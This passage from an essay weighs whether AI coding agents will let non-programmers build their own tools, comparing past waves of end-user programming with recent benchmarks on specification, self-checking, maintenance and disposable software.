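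O'Reilly's *The end of programming as we know it* describes earlier changes that each ended one kind of programming and started another. The first programmers connected circuits by hand. Their successors entered binary code with switches, and later programmers used assembly language, then Fortran and COBOL.

Both arguments are mainly about programmers' jobs, but programmers can stay busy while end users build far more. This happened with spreadsheets in the 1990s, when millions of office workers wrote formulas and the software industry also grew. Low unemployment among programmers is therefore not evidence that the shop owner can't make her own label tool.

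The record is also short. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, puts the chance of success next time at:

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

If five waves of tools all failed to let most people make their own software, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the sixth will succeed at 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent. If the spreadsheet is added as a sixth past wave that succeeded, the chance for the seventh is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. The rule assumes that every wave is alike, which the two sides dispute, so the percentages mostly show that six cases can't settle much.

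In *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. He argued that people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and that fifty years of research on programming languages had done nothing to help. He thought the earlier tools failed because a person still had to program. Sarkar (2023) put a similar point as a question in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, since researchers in the field had largely tried to help non-experts learn enough code.

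AI agents differ in kind from FOCUS. A FOCUS user who left something out got a report without it. FOCUS could not interpret a vague request, ask what the user meant or test whether the report worked. An agent can do all three, at least to some extent. The sceptics' best reply is that every generation of tools reduced the coding but left people to specify, check and maintain the software, work that Brooks thought no language could remove. There is now some evidence on each of these tasks.

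Both sides of the debate over specification can cite Li and colleagues' experiment with freelance jobs. Letting the agent ask questions closed about 62 percent of the gap between its results with an incomplete request and its results with the full requirements, which no earlier tool could do. But the simulated client knew every requirement and only had to repeat it, whereas the shop owner may never have thought about what should happen to a product name that is too long. Once she answers a question, she is also no longer using a single prompt.

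The strongest argument that AI tools differ fundamentally from earlier ones is that agents can check their own work. They now run what they build and repair many of the faults they find, which helps to explain the rapid gains on Vibe Code Bench. A 1985 report generator could do nothing comparable. The remaining faults are the ones an agent can't see or doesn't look for. In the FeatureArc experiment, agents overlooked an earlier mistake in about 95 percent of the stages that came after it.

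Software maintenance looks most like the old pattern. On SlopCodeBench, where agents keep extending their own programs, strict scores have barely risen, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 9.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 16.3 percent. Todd would warn against reading too much into low scores, and ViBench's first scores also looked hopeless. He says he went wrong partly by overlooking that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. By that standard, the difference between the two SlopCodeBench scores is most of a doubling.

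The earlier record of end-user software is a poor guide to how much of the coding and testing AI will take over, and forecasters who relied on it would have underestimated that share. It is still a fairly good guide to what people find hard once the coding is done. If scores on strictly graded long projects rise in 2027 as one-prompt scores did in 2026, sceptics will lose their best evidence about software maintenance. They could still point to users, such as a shop owner, who don't know what they want until they see it, though those users may need only a second prompt.

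### Software to throw away

On a third view, much of this dispute is irrelevant. If software costs almost nothing to make, people can use it for a week and discard it, so it hardly matters whether anyone can maintain it. Schmidt's TikTok command is an extreme example, since the program has one hour to succeed. Burch's shader tool is a more ordinary one. Wang Xiaoyi, the management professor whom Chen interviewed, expects software in general to become more disposable.

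The economics are already favourable for small tools. Model fees are so low that the user's time matters more. At six changes a year and half an hour each, repairs cost the shop owner three hours a year. Instead, she could save up the changes and order a new tool every January. Say that takes an hour, plus ten minutes to describe and test each change she has ever wanted:

| | Changes so far | Repair that year | Rebuild that year |
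|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Year 2 | 12 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Year 3 | 18 | 3 hours | 4 hours |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Rebuilding a tool takes more work as its owner learns more about it, while the work of a year's repairs depends only on that year's changes. Throwing software away makes most sense when it is new or when its users have needed little from it. A complete written list of what the tool should do would change this comparison.

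Rebuilding also brings back the chance variation seen in Vals AI's repeated builds. The new label tool may fix the margins but lose the currency sign, and the Saturday assistant has to learn where the print button is now.

Figures on how long people keep their tools would help, but they could easily mislead. If nine in ten applications have no users after a month, believers in disposable software will say that people finished the job, while sceptics will say that the applications didn't work. The figures would be the same in either case, so somebody would have to ask the makers why they stopped using their applications.

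The view is weakest where software stores other people's information. A deleted spreadsheet is gone, but an online application may keep running after its maker stops visiting it, with its database still open to strangers. If the shop owner stops using a delivery-label tool after one Christmas, she still has to delete her customers' addresses from the server.
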